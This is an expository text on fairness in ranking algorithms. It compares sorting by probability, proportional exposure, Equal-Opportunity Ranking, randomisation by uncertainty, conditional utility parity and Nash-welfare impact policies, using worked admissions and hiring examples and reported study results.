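A college has 12,000 applicants and 500 places. The model has a lot of data on the 10,000 applicants from the majority group. It gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 0.1 chance. These predictions are calibrated, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. If staff read applications from most to least likely to be qualified and admit every qualified person, they fill all 500 places after about 556 applications and never reach the minority group.

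The groups' average merits are almost identical, at 0.100 for the minority and 0.099 for the majority. The sorted order gives the minority more exposure on average when exposure is measured with logarithmic weights over the whole list. Minority members take positions 1,001 to 3,000 and average 0.092, while the majority averages 0.083 because 9,000 of its members are at the bottom. Making exposure proportional to merit would therefore move the minority further down.

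Exposure weights that drop to zero where the staff stop reading work only slightly better. Staff would then read applications from each group roughly in proportion to its size, as under a head-count quota. By the time they had filled the places, they would have read about 109 minority applications and found 11 qualified people. That is 5% of the minority's qualified applicants, compared with 49% of the majority's.

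### Equal-Opportunity Ranking

Rastogi and Joachims propose that every prefix of the list should contain the same fraction of each group's expected relevant candidates. If $p_i$ is the estimated probability that candidate $i$ is relevant, the condition for groups $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in A,\ \text{top }k}p_i}{\sum_{i\in A}p_i}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B,\ \text{top }k}p_i}{\sum_{i\in B}p_i}\qquad\text{for every }k.$$

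A single list can't satisfy this exactly, so their algorithm keeps the gap between the two fractions small. It sorts each group by probability. At each position in the list, it compares the best remaining candidate from each group and picks the one that leaves the smaller gap. They prove a limit on the gap, which is 0.07 percentage points in the college example, and show that each prefix of the list contains nearly as many relevant candidates as possible for its gap.

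The majority has 990 expected qualified applicants. Reading one of its strong applicants covers 0.9/990, or 0.091%, of that total, while reading a minority applicant covers 0.1/200, or 0.05%, of the minority's. To cover both groups at the same rate, the list contains nearly two minority applicants for each majority one. When the places are full, staff have admitted 416 majority and 84 minority applicants, which is 42% of the qualified people in each group. A lottery among all the qualified applicants would give the same split on average. However, staff have to read 1,302 applications instead of 556.

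The method is also robust to one kind of label bias. Only each person's share of their group's total matters, so the ranking stays the same if the labels understate everyone in a group by the same factor. For example, halving every minority applicant's probability to 0.05 would not change the ranking, while proportional exposure would halve the minority's exposure relative to the majority's.

### Randomising according to uncertainty

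Singh and colleagues apply their rule to individuals, who should each reach the top $k$ as often as they are likely to belong there. A policy can satisfy this fully without a linear programme by using Thompson sampling, which draws a merit value for each person from the distribution that the evidence supports and sorts people by those values.

In the college example, each draw marks about 990 majority and 200 minority applicants as qualified and shuffles them at the top of the list. A marked minority applicant is really qualified only a tenth of the time, so the staff still find few of them:

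| Reading order | Applications read to fill 500 places | Majority admitted | Minority admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by probability | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| Readings in proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
| Randomised by uncertainty | 716 | 488 | 12 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,302 | 416 | 84 |
| Random order | about 5,040 | 416 | 84 |

Randomisation protects each person according to their own odds, but it doesn't compensate a group for the model's ignorance about it.

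However, a fairness constraint can give the site a reason to improve its merit estimates for the group. Suppose one majority candidate has a known merit of 1. Of ten minority candidates, one has a merit of 1.1 and the others have none, but the model can't distinguish between them. A site that only maximises utility recommends the majority candidate and gets 1, so identifying the best candidate would gain it just 0.1. A site that fully follows the constraint has to pick a minority candidate at random, which yields 0.11 on average, so identifying the best candidate would gain it 0.99. Whether fairness always strengthens this incentive is an open question.

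On film ratings, full randomisation lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most two in the most extreme settings. In the conference paper recommender, it roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and users looked at about 10.8 pages with or without it. Users who got the randomised lists read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, though they bookmarked more. None of the differences in engagement were statistically significant, but with groups of 213 and 248 users the test could easily miss a real loss.

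### How the criteria compare in tests

Rastogi and Joachims ran these methods on synthetic groups of similar size, where the model predicted relevance well for one group and poorly for the other. In the table, unfairness is the gap between the two groups' fractions, summed over all positions. The gain is how many more relevant candidates the reader finds than with a random order, also summed over positions.

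| Ranking | Unfairness, large difference in uncertainty | Gain | Unfairness, small difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by probability | 15.4 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1.1 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| Proportional exposure | 9.2 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| FA\*IR | 13.3 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| Equal representation | 11.1 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| Randomised by uncertainty | 11.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
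| Random order | 6.0 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |

Equal-Opportunity Ranking predictably came first on unfairness, because its algorithm minimises that measure. The measure also scores single lists, which counts against lotteries that are fair only on average. The results for gain are more informative. Equal-Opportunity Ranking kept 86% of the gain from sorting when the difference in uncertainty was large, and almost all of it when the difference was small. Equal representation, which fills places in proportion to group size, was less fair and slightly less useful to the reader.

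Proportional exposure can disadvantage either group. In the synthetic test it disadvantaged the poorly known group, whose members sat in the middle of the list, as in the college example. In a smaller example, with 17 well-known candidates and 8 poorly known ones, it disadvantaged the well-known group. Both groups had the same expected number of relevant people, so they had to receive equal total exposure, and the smaller group took most of the top places.

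Equal-Opportunity Ranking also kept the gap near zero on US census records, where the researchers used an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for relevance and checked the results against the true labels. The exposure-based programme and FA\*IR were too slow for these lists of up to about 20,000 people. In an audit of Amazon search results, the logged rankings had larger gaps at some prefixes than an equal-opportunity ranking would. This may be because Amazon favoured its own brands, but the researchers don't treat it as proof because they had to use their own relevance model instead of Amazon's.

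The guarantee requires calibrated predictions for each group and a reviewer who recognises every relevant candidate. Reading more minority applications won't help if the readers are prejudiced, but otherwise it produces new labels for the group the model has the least data on.

### Gaps hidden inside categories

A group's average can also be fair while its members do badly in particular categories. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, from October 2026, defines the problem for a site's users. A user's utility is the exposure the ranking gives to the items that interest them, divided by the most it could give. Utility parity requires the same average utility for two groups of users, such as women and men. Conditional utility parity requires each category of items to contribute the same amount to both groups' utility.

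Suppose women and men on a job site both have an average utility of 0.6. Women get 0.2 from managerial jobs and 0.4 from administrative ones, while men get 0.4 from managerial jobs and 0.2 from administrative ones. The site satisfies utility parity but fails the conditional version. Any site that satisfies the conditional version also satisfies utility parity, because the category utilities add up to the total.

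One simulation had 8,000 users and 300 job offers, with interests that didn't depend on gender. The training records sometimes omitted women's interest in managerial jobs and men's interest in administrative ones. As the omissions increased, the overall gender gap stayed near zero while the gaps within the two categories widened. Choosing a different mixture of already trained rankers closed these gaps, but the available rankers could do this only by moving towards a random order, which lowered utility for both groups. When each category had to keep at least 90% of its original utility, the mixture usually stayed with a single ranker and the gaps remained.

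With a larger set of 19 rankers and real film ratings, the same 90% target worked better. The gap between women and men narrowed in all six genres, and utility changed by less than 10% in each genre. A competing method, which equalises each genre's share of the lists regardless of what users like, closed the gap in romance by halving women's utility there.

A gap within a category can also reflect different interests. For example, women's managerial score will be lower if fewer women want managerial jobs. The researchers suggest a variant that counts only the users interested in each category. Its scores don't add up to overall utility, so a site would have to check overall parity separately.

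Job seekers can face the same kind of gap, as on the earlier site that favours men for director jobs and women for assistant jobs. An auditor would find it by computing the ratio of exposure to merit separately for each kind of job, but each ratio would then rest on fewer clicks, which makes the merit estimate noisier.

### Equal exposure, unequal outcomes

Even accurate merit estimates don't guarantee that exposure leads to jobs. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose four of ten candidates from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. Each of the three candidate lists had seven men and three women, and some participants saw the lists re-ranked by LinkedIn's algorithm. For help with moving house, re-ranking raised women's share of first choices from 10% to 28%.

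The algorithm puts the women in places 3, 5 and 8 in all three lists. For moving jobs, women were 61% of first choices in the list where their records were better than the men's, but 12% and 9% in the other two. Each figure comes from only about 60 participants. The pooled analysis found that women were less likely to be among the four chosen for moving jobs than for event staffing, after accounting for their records and positions.

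*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) proposes targeting the benefit each item receives, called its impact. Impact can be the expected number of relevant users who see the item, or another benefit such as revenue. A policy should be envy-free, meaning that no item would gain impact by swapping its positions with another item's. It should also give every item at least as much impact as a random order would.

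The example has two users and two items, which can be thought of as two employers and two job seekers, X and Y. Each employer looks only at the first place in the ranking. The first employer finds X relevant with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.3, and the second finds X relevant with probability 0.5 and Y with probability 0.4.

| Policy | Impact on X | Impact on Y | Total for employers |
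|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Highest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Proportional exposure leaves Y worse off than a random order, and Y would get 0.42 if it had X's places. The policy in the last row maximises the product of the two impacts, known as Nash social welfare, by showing X to the first employer and Y to the second. In simulations where some items were much more popular than others, proportional exposure left up to 40% of items more than 10% worse off than a random order. The Nash policy did this to almost none, but it gave users less utility. A version of the Nash policy that weights each item by its merit produced much less envy than proportional exposure, with at most about 4% less utility.

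The approach needs users with different tastes. If all employers judge candidates alike, every candidate envies those with more exposure, so an envy-free policy must give them all equal exposure. That greatly lowers DCG when the candidates differ widely in relevance.

The Nash policy can also separate groups by type of job. If the first employer is hiring a director and the second an assistant, the policy never shows Y for the director's job, even if Y's 0.3 is due to prejudice. If the designer counts pay as part of the impact and the director earns twice as much as the assistant, the policy puts Y first for the director's job a sixth of the time.

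Exposure has practical advantages as a target. A site controls it and can compute it before anyone responds to the list, and equal exposure requires no relevance estimates. Measuring impact requires estimating how each user would respond to each item, and those estimates may contain the same errors that distort merit. The Nash policy doesn't change if the estimates understate an item by the same factor for every user, but prejudice is seldom that uniform. Saito and Joachims found their results robust to noisy predictions, but they added noise of the same size to every item, so the test doesn't cover estimates that are worse for one group.

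In the study by Sühr and colleagues, giving women better positions through re-ranking also raised their share of first choices for all three jobs. A site could therefore enforce an exposure rule and separately track each group's hires per unit of exposure, to see where employers treat equally visible candidates differently.
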